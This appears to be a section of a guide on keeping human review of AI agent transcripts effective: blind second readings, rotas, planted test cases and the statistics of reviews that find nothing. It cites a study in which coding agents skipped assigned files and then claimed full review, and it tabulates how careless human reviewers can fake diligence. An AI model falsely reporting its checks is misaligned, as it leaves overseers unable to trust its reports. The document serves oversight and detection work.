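The last column is optimistic because real readers make mistakes for some of the same reasons, but the difference between the two rules is still large. When most readers miss a problem, a correct flag usually comes from only one person and is lost in a majority vote. Voting removes nearly all false alarms, but there are few to remove. If three readers each wrongly flag one fine transcript in 1,000, investigating every flag would mean about eight false alarms a year. Catching more of the serious problems is worth that small amount of extra work.

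### Why the second reader should not see the first verdict

Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, studied what second readers do when they can see a first reader's conclusions. Four radiologists read mammograms from 220 women, 85 of whom had cancer. For each case, they saw the first reader's marks, which they could accept, dismiss or add to. The first reader was either one of five other radiologists or a commercial AI system. The researchers chose at random which it would be and whether to tell the second reader.

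The results below count each breast once for each of the four second readers.

| First reader's result | Number | Second reader got it right |
|---|---|---|
| Marked a cancer | 316 | 303 (96%) |
| Missed a cancer | 52 | 20 (38%) |
| Marked a healthy breast | 394 | 193 (49%) |
| Passed a healthy breast | 998 | 943 (94%) |

Second readers mostly did well when the first reader was right and badly when the first reader was wrong. The first reader's marks may have influenced them, but a cancer that one reader misses is also likely to be harder for the next to spot. The study had no comparison group who read without seeing the marks, so it can't show how much each factor contributed.

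Second readers rejected 63% of the AI's false marks on large, harmless calcium deposits but only 21% of those on harmless masses. Most of the real cancers were masses, so false marks on masses probably looked more plausible. In a transcript review, a first reader's note that "the user seems to have approved this deletion" could mislead a second reader in the same way if it is wrong but believable.

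The radiologists were more sceptical of the AI than of their colleagues. For first readings of equal accuracy, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high when the reading came from the AI, mainly because the second readers rejected more of its false marks. They corrected an error in 19.1% of cases when they knew whether the first reader was human or an AI, and in 13.6% when they didn't.

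Scepticism did not always help, as they also dismissed 13 cancers that the AI had correctly marked. Final decisions were less accurate overall after an AI first reading (80.8%) than after a human one (85.0%), because the AI had made more false marks. The experiment was also unlike ordinary screening, where cancer is much rarer and a second reader would have even more reason to trust an unmarked image.

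A second reader who knows that a colleague has passed a transcript may stop early, and the log would then show two approvals based on one careful reading. The team should therefore hide the first reader's verdict, notes and flags until the second reader has recorded a judgement, just as it should hide a filter's scores. It should also mix flagged and unflagged transcripts in the second batch.

Once both readers have answered, they can compare notes, but neither should be able to talk the other out of a flag before it reaches the keeper.

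### A rota for the weekly review

For a team that reads 50 transcripts a week, a six-month term could work like this:

| Period | Main reader | Blind second reading |
|---|---|---|
| Months 1 to 5 | Current reader, 50 a week | A colleague reads 10 of the same transcripts once a month |
| Month 6, first two weeks | Current reader, 50 a week | The successor reads 10 of the same transcripts each week |
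| Month 6, last two weeks | Successor, 50 a week | The outgoing reader reads 10 of the same transcripts each week |

The successor can practise while someone more experienced is still there to answer questions. The outgoing reader, like the departing audit partners in China, knows that another person will soon look at the same material. The review's owner and reader should not change at the same time, so that one person always knows which problems are unresolved.

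The outgoing reader also writes a handover note of a page or two. It should list the agents under review and what each may do, recent changes to the sampling script, and every open flag with the name of the person handling it. A separate page should list the oddities the reader has learned to ignore, with the reasons. The successor should write down everything that looks strange during the first two weeks of overlap, and only then read that page. Otherwise, they may inherit the old reader's blind spots.

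Over a year, the second readings cover 180 transcripts and take about 30 hours, compared with about 430 hours for the main review. If the team draws these transcripts at random from all runs, they will include a bad one only about once every five or six years. If it draws them from a filtered sample in which 4.5% are bad, they will include about eight bad ones a year, and even an attentive first reader will have missed one or two of those. The keeper can occasionally plant a case to see whether both readers catch it.

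On a smaller team, two people can simply swap the roles of main and second reader every six months. If only one person knows how to read the transcripts, the team could trade with another team. Once a month, each reader would read ten of the other's transcripts, learning enough about the other's agents to take over if needed.

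## Judging whether a review that finds nothing still works

Even with planted cases, a rota and second readings in place, most weeks the manager hears that the reader read 50 transcripts and flagged none. A long run of these reports is weak evidence about the reader. If anything, it counts slightly against the reader, because someone who misses problems flags nothing in more weeks than someone who catches them.

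### How much a silent quarter or year can show

A random transcript leads to a find only if it is bad and the reader flags it. The chance that n transcripts produce no finds at all is therefore

(1 − prevalence × hit rate)^n

In the running example, the reviewer reads 650 transcripts each quarter. The attentive reader has a (1 − 0.0008)^650 chance of finding nothing, or 59%, and the skimmer has a (1 − 0.0002)^650 chance, or 88%. The likelihood ratio is therefore about 1.5, meaning that a quarter with no findings is about 1.5 times as likely with a skimmer as with an attentive reader.

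| Period without a find | Chance with the attentive reader | Chance with the skimmer | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| One week (50 transcripts) | 96% | 99% | 1.03 |
| One quarter (650) | 59% | 88% | 1.5 |
| One year (2,600) | 12% | 59% | 4.8 |

The manager can also multiply their prior odds that the reader is skimming by this ratio to get the updated odds. Suppose the manager initially thinks the reader is equally likely to be attentive or skimming. After a silent quarter, the odds of skimming are 1.5 to 1, or 60%. After a silent year, they are 4.8 to 1, or 83%. A manager who was initially 80% sure that the reader was attentive would be at roughly even odds after the silent year.

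Even this modest evidence depends on knowing how common bad transcripts are. If only one transcript in 10,000 is bad, an attentive reader has an 81% chance of finding nothing in a year and a skimmer has a 95% chance, so the skimmer is only 1.2 times as likely to find nothing.

A find is much stronger evidence than a silent week, because the attentive reader is four times as likely as the skimmer to flag a bad transcript. A year with two finds favours the attentive reader by about 3.4 to 1 (4 × 4 / 4.8). Silence is also stronger evidence when bad transcripts are common. If the team reads a filtered sample in which 4.5% are bad, the attentive reader has a 2.6% chance of finding nothing in 100 transcripts, compared with 40% for the skimmer, a ratio of about 16 after two weeks. But the filter may have stopped selecting bad transcripts, so the manager should check it before blaming the reader.

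Managers usually care less about the reader than about the agents, and here silence sets a limit that is looser than it sounds. If a reader finds nothing in n transcripts, the team can be 95% confident that the prevalence is below about

3 / (n × hit rate)

The 3 is there because a reader who should make three finds on average has about a 5% chance of making none. If the attentive reader finds nothing in a year, fewer than about one run in 690 is bad. If the company's agents do 50,000 runs a week, that could still be 72 bad runs a week. For the skimmer, the limit is one in 173, or almost 290 bad runs a week. If nobody knows the reader's hit rate, the team can't calculate a limit.

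*AS 2201*, a standard from the PCAOB, the US regulator of company auditors, requires auditors to test a control directly before concluding that it works. They may not infer this from finding no errors in their own checks of the accounts, although a clean result can help them decide how much testing to do. Similarly, a year without customer complaints might justify testing a transcript review less often, but it can't replace the test.

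### How many planted cases it takes

Planting known bad transcripts directly tests whether the reader is paying attention. The skimmer misses a planted case 80% of the time and the attentive reader 20% of the time, so a single miss favours skimming by 4 to 1, which is almost as much evidence as a year in which the review finds nothing. A single catch favours attentive reading by the same factor. These ratios hold only if the planted cases are about as hard as real ones and the reader doesn't recognise them as planted.

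A more likely problem is that a reader has slipped from catching 80% of problems to catching 50%. One result is weak evidence either way, because a miss is only 2.5 times as likely from the weaker reader, and a catch is only 1.6 times as likely from the better one. The team needs to collect several results and decide in advance how low a score should trigger a warning.

| Planted cases | Warn if the reader catches | Chance of a warning at an 80% hit rate | At 50% | At 20% |
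|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 or fewer | 6% | 50% | 94% |
| 10 | 5 or fewer | 3% | 62% | 99% |
| 20 | 12 or fewer | 3% | 87% | Over 99% |

These figures come from the binomial distribution, which gives the chance of catching exactly k cases out of n as

C(n, k) × h^k × (1 − h)^(n − k)

where h is the hit rate and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k cases from n. Adding up the chances for every score at or below the threshold gives the chance of a warning.

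Ten and 20 planted cases give about the same rate of false warnings, but with ten the team would have more than a one-in-three chance of overlooking a reader who catches only half the problems. At one planted case a week, the 20-case test takes 20 weeks, so a reader who starts to slip in January could miss half the problems until late May, when the team has a full set of results.

Passing the test still leaves much doubt about a reader's true hit rate. If a reader catches 16 of 20 cases, the 95% confidence interval runs from 56% to 94%.

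If four people share the reading, each sees only about five planted cases in 20 weeks, which is too few to judge any one reader. Suppose a reader gets a warning for catching two or fewer of the five. A reader who has slipped to catching half of planted cases then has a 50% chance of not getting a warning. If all four readers are good, there is still a 21% chance that at least one gets an undeserved warning.

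The team can combine the four readers' scores to judge the review as a whole, but the combined score can hide one bad reader. If three readers catch 90% of the planted cases and the fourth catches 20%, the combined score triggers a warning only about 9% of the time. The owner could instead respond to a low individual score by planting more cases with that person, perhaps ten over the next five weeks, and decide based on the new results.

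Ranking readers takes even more cases. Buser and colleagues calculated how many planted images airport screeners had to see before their scores were reliable. Reliability is the share of the variation between people's scores that comes from real differences between them rather than chance. A common recommendation is a reliability of at least 0.7 for a first indication and at least 0.8 if the score has consequences for the person.

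| Reliability | Planted images per screener, on average | Time needed at one a week |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 125 | 2.4 years |
| 0.8 | 214 | 4.1 years |
| 0.9 | 481 | 9.3 years |

These averages fit the formula n / (n + 54), where n is the number of planted images. With 20 images, reliability would be about 0.27, so nearly three quarters of the variation between scores would be due to chance. Transcript readers may need fewer cases, because the screeners had all passed the same selection and training and were probably more alike than an attentive reader and a skimmer. Still, a team should not use a few months of scores to decide which of two decent readers is better.

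Easy cases make the problem worse. In the first half-year of the airport data, 93 images per screener were enough for a reliability of 0.7. By the eighth half-year, screeners needed 189, because average scores had risen and most screeners were bunched near the top. Buser and colleagues advise airports to replace more images, starting with the easiest, when the average hit rate approaches 90%. A transcript team has a stronger reason to replace easy cases, since a case that every reader catches uses up a whole week's planting.

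### Why confidence and activity are poor guides

Twenty weeks is a long wait, so managers also look for quicker signs, such as how sure the reader seems, how long they take and how many checks they do. *Looks Fine to Me* measured several of these signs in an experiment in which 36 people with at least basic knowledge of Python each used an AI coding agent to complete six short tasks.

The agent's code was correct in two of the six tasks. In two others, it had an error that made the automatic checks fail, with a comment explaining the problem. In the remaining two, it had a silent defect, an error that passed the checks. In one of these, the code totaled a customer's charges but ignored refunds. The researchers had told participants that the checks covered only basic functions and didn't guarantee that the code met every requirement.

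Participants fixed the silent defect in 28 of 71 tasks (39%). They were almost as confident when they failed as when they succeeded. In 34 of the 43 failures (79%), they rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. After the first three tasks, the researchers showed participants their results, but participants didn't get better at judging whether they were right.

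Time spent was more informative. Participants averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they dealt with the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Part of the gap is probably time spent fixing the defect and testing the repair, so slow work can result from finding a problem as well as help someone find it.

Participants' ratings of their own thoroughness were useful only when compared with the same person's other ratings. Sixteen people caught one silent defect and missed the other, and on average they rated themselves 0.93 points more thorough on the one they caught. But people who generally rated themselves high did not check more than people who rated themselves low. A manager could learn something from a reader's ratings dropping from the usual 4 to a 2, but not from comparing two readers' ratings.

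Being busy was not a good sign either. When participants caught a defect, they spent about 62% of the time not typing, perhaps because they were reading or thinking, compared with 43% when they missed it. Neither eye movements nor heart and breathing measurements from a watch were reliable signs.

The researchers also traced where each attempt failed. In 65 of the 71 tasks, participants did at least one check beyond the compulsory one, so nearly all could truthfully have said they reviewed the code. In 23 tasks the extra checks were generic, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own work. In 40, participants tested something specific to the task. The result could reveal the defect in 35 of those, but participants overlooked it in five. To expose the refund error, for instance, someone had to enter a charge and an equal refund and notice that the balance wasn't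 zero.

A transcript reader can scroll through every page, search for the word "error" and read the agent's summary without checking whether the user had allowed a deletion. The review's owner will learn more by asking the reader which permission they compared the deletion with than by asking whether they are confident.

The experiment also hints at how long a failure keeps people alert. When a silent defect came directly after a task with a visible failure, participants fixed it in 12 of 24 cases. When one correct task came in between, they fixed it in only 1 of 11. If that is typical, finding a bad transcript may make a reviewer read the next one more carefully, but few after it. But the second figure comes from only six people, and the tasks varied in difficulty, with success rates from 8% to 75%. Overall, participants fixed silent defects at about the same rate before a visible failure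 (39%) as after one (40%).

These results come from short laboratory tasks in which the agent's code was wrong two thirds of the time, so the hit rates do not transfer to a weekly review where problems are rare. The finding about confidence is more likely to carry over, because a transcript reader hears about mistakes even less often than the participants did.

### Signs of careful reading, and how a reader can fake them

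**Time per transcript.** Mitchell and colleagues suggest checking whether review time falls while the approval rate stays the same, and whether it fails to rise when the agent's work becomes more complex. But reviewers can also get faster with practice. *Analytics for Quality Assurance for Item Pools (AQuAP)* (2026), which describes quality control for banks of test questions, tracks reviewers' speed to see whether they are becoming more efficient. Organisations could therefore interpret the same drop in review time as either progress or a warning.

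Time is most useful as a lower limit. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) expresses this as

V × L ≤ C

where V is the number of items to review, L is the time that one proper review takes and C is the reviewer time available. It cites research on patent examiners, whose promotions reduce the hours they get for each application. After a promotion, they search less and grant more patents, and the patents they grant are less likely to be valid. At ten minutes per transcript, a reader whose calendar has room for only three hours can read at most 18 carefully, whatever the log shows. Having enough time doesn't prove that someone reads carefully, but having too little proves that they don't.

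The clock should start when the reader opens a transcript, because the delay before that is only waiting.

**Comments and questions.** Mitchell and colleagues also propose tracking whether a reviewer asks for more information when the stakes rise, and whether they disagree with the agent less often over time. A reviewer who stops asking engineers about odd commands may have lost interest or may have learned the answers.

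**Runs of approvals.** Yu and colleagues recommend a second look whenever one reviewer approves a long series of pull requests in a row, and AQuAP allows for retraining reviewers who pass every question. Both measures make sense where reviewers normally object to a fair share of the items. In the running example, even the attentive reader flags about one transcript in 550, counting false alarms, so they will often go 11 weeks without a flag. A run of 500 approvals is therefore little evidence that the reader has stopped paying attention, though in the filtered sample a run of 100 is already suspicious.

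To check whether the reader is still paying attention, the owner can pick a transcript the reader passed earlier that day and ask what the agent did and why it was acceptable. Someone who has read 50 similar files will forget most of them, so the owner should choose one with a memorable event, such as a large deletion. A reader who doesn't remember the deletion may never have reached it. This test takes a few minutes, but it shows only whether the reader took in that one event.

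All of these signs become less useful once readers know that their pay or reputation depends on them.

| Sign of trouble | Why a careful reader might show it | How a careless reader could hide it |
|---|---|---|
| Less time per transcript | Practice, or shorter transcripts | Leave each file open while doing something else |
| Fewer comments or questions | Better agents, or growing knowledge | Paste in stock remarks |
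| A long run of approvals | Few bad transcripts | Flag something trivial every few weeks |
| Forgetting a decision | Too many similar files | Note one striking detail from each file |
| Low self-rated thoroughness | Honesty | Always report a 5 |

Some of these tricks do more harm than the carelessness they hide. Trivial flags waste investigators' time, and a reader who looks for one striking detail per file may pay less attention to everything else.

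Readers can also get an AI model to write comments that look thorough. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a study in which coding agents skipped files they had been asked to review in 68% of runs. In 80% of those runs, they claimed to have reviewed everything or didn't mention the gap. The paper argues that a claim of verification should include what was checked and where, separately from how confident the checker is. The same format suits human readers, because colleagues can check a review against the messages it cites, which they can't do with a statement of confidence.

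The owner can still use these signs to decide where to look more closely. If a reader's time per transcript halves in a month, the owner can ask why, plant a few extra cases or arrange a blind second reading. It is best to compare readers with their own past work, watch several signs together and avoid rewarding or penalizing readers for any of them.

### Why two readers' overlap is not enough

When two people read the same transcripts, the team might hope to estimate how many problems both missed. Ecologists count animals in a similar way: they catch and mark some, release them, and see how many of the next catch carry a mark. If the first reader finds a bad transcripts, the second finds b, and m of these are the same, the estimated total is

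a × b / m

Suppose two readers each find 60 bad transcripts, and 48 of these were found by both. The estimated total is 60 × 60 / 48 = 75. Together they have found 72 different ones, so they have probably missed about three.

The formula assumes that the two readers miss things independently, but real readers tend to miss the same hard cases. Suppose there are 100 bad transcripts, half easy and half hard, and each reader catches 90% of the easy ones and 30% of the hard ones. Each reader finds 60, including 45 that both find, so the formula estimates a total of 80. Together they have found 75, so the estimate implies that they missed five, when they actually missed 25.

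The method breaks down when there are hardly any finds. Two attentive readers who both read all 2,600 transcripts in a year will share fewer than two finds on average. In about 19% of years they will share none, and the formula then divides by zero. For two skimmers, this happens in about 90% of years.

A common correction, (a + 1)(b + 1)/(m + 1) − 1, avoids dividing by zero. But if neither reader finds anything, the corrected estimate is zero problems, even if both signed the form without opening a file. If both find only the same single transcript, the estimate is one, which suggests they missed nothing, however many they actually missed.

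Reading from a filtered sample helps only a little, because two attentive readers following the proposed rota would still have only about five finds in common each year. A change of one or two in that number alters the estimate considerably. Planted cases avoid this problem because the team knows how many there are. Second readings are still worth doing for the problems and disagreements they reveal.

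### What an outsider should ask to see

A customer, regulator or board member deciding whether to rely on a review usually sees only the company's description of it. *Meaningful human involvement*, from the UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, shows how unreliable that description can be. Employers who used automated scores to sift job applicants told the ICO that hiring managers reviewed the scores and chose the candidates themselves. But the employers could not consistently show how they kept managers from relying too heavily on the scores when there were many applications, and the ICO often saw evidence that managers were unlikely to look at the lower-scoring candidates at all. The findings came out in March 2026 and drew on contact with more than 30 employers, according to a summary by the law firm A&O Shearman, *ICO publishes guidance regarding regulatory expectations*.

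Auditors face the same question when a company relies on its managers to review the accounts every month. The PCAOB's *Considerations for Audits of Internal Control Over Financial Reporting* (2013) warns that checking for a signature "provides little or no evidence by itself" that such a review is effective. In 46 of the 309 audits covered by the PCAOB's 2010 inspections, the audit firm didn't have enough evidence for its opinion on the company's controls. Inspectors often cited too little testing of management reviews as one of the failures.

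Much of what the regulator expects of auditors also applies to a transcript review. An outsider could ask for the following:

1. **Proof that the sample is complete.** The company should show the query that selects transcripts and compare the number of runs it draws from with an independent count. Inspectors criticised audit firms that relied on a report without testing the query behind it.
2. **Planted-case results as raw numbers.** "90% caught" could mean nine out of ten or 180 out of 200. The outsider should also ask what kinds of fault the cases contained, who wrote them and who knew about them.
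3. **Problems that came to light some other way.** For each serious incident that a customer or engineer reported, the company should say whether the transcript was in the sample and, if so, whether the reader passed it. These are real misses, and auditors likewise have to consider errors that a control failed to catch.
4. **The history of several flags.** Each should have a date, an investigator, a conclusion and, where necessary, a change to the agent.
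5. **The reader's time, training and authority.** The outsider should check that the hours are sufficient for the number of transcripts. They should also ask whether the reader reports to the person whose agent is under review.
6. **Changes since the last test.** Inspectors found firms that had tested a control months before the end of the year and then simply asked whether anything had changed. If the company has replaced the agent's model or the reader since the last test, it needs new results.
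7. **What the company did about a bad result.** A company that has planted cases for two years should be able to describe at least one disappointing score and its response. If it has none, the cases may be too easy.

Auditors also repeat some of a manager's reviews to see whether they reach the same conclusions. An outsider can do this with 20 transcripts that the reader passed. This shows whether the reader's notes match the transcripts, and it may reveal missing pages. But there is a 98% chance that none of the 20 is bad, so the exercise reveals almost nothing about the hit rate.

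To measure that, the outsider can write planted cases that the company's readers have never seen and give them to the person who keeps the company's list. Even three cases are useful, because the skimmer has about a 51% chance of missing all three, while the attentive reader has less than a 1% chance. But catching all three doesn't prove that a reader is good, because someone with a 50% hit rate would also do so one time in eight.

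Finally, the outsider should ask the company how common bad runs could be, given that its review found none. Suppose its reader has caught 16 of 20 realistic planted cases and found nothing in a year of random transcripts. Using 56%, the low end of the range for the hit rate, the company can reasonably claim that fewer than about one run in 485 is bad. At 50,000 runs a week, there could still be about 100 bad runs every week. If the harm from that many would be unacceptable, the outsider should ask for a larger or filtered sample, or for limits on what the agents can do. A company with no planted-case results has no measured hit rate to use in this calculation, and the outsider should not count its year without findings as evidence that the agents are safe.
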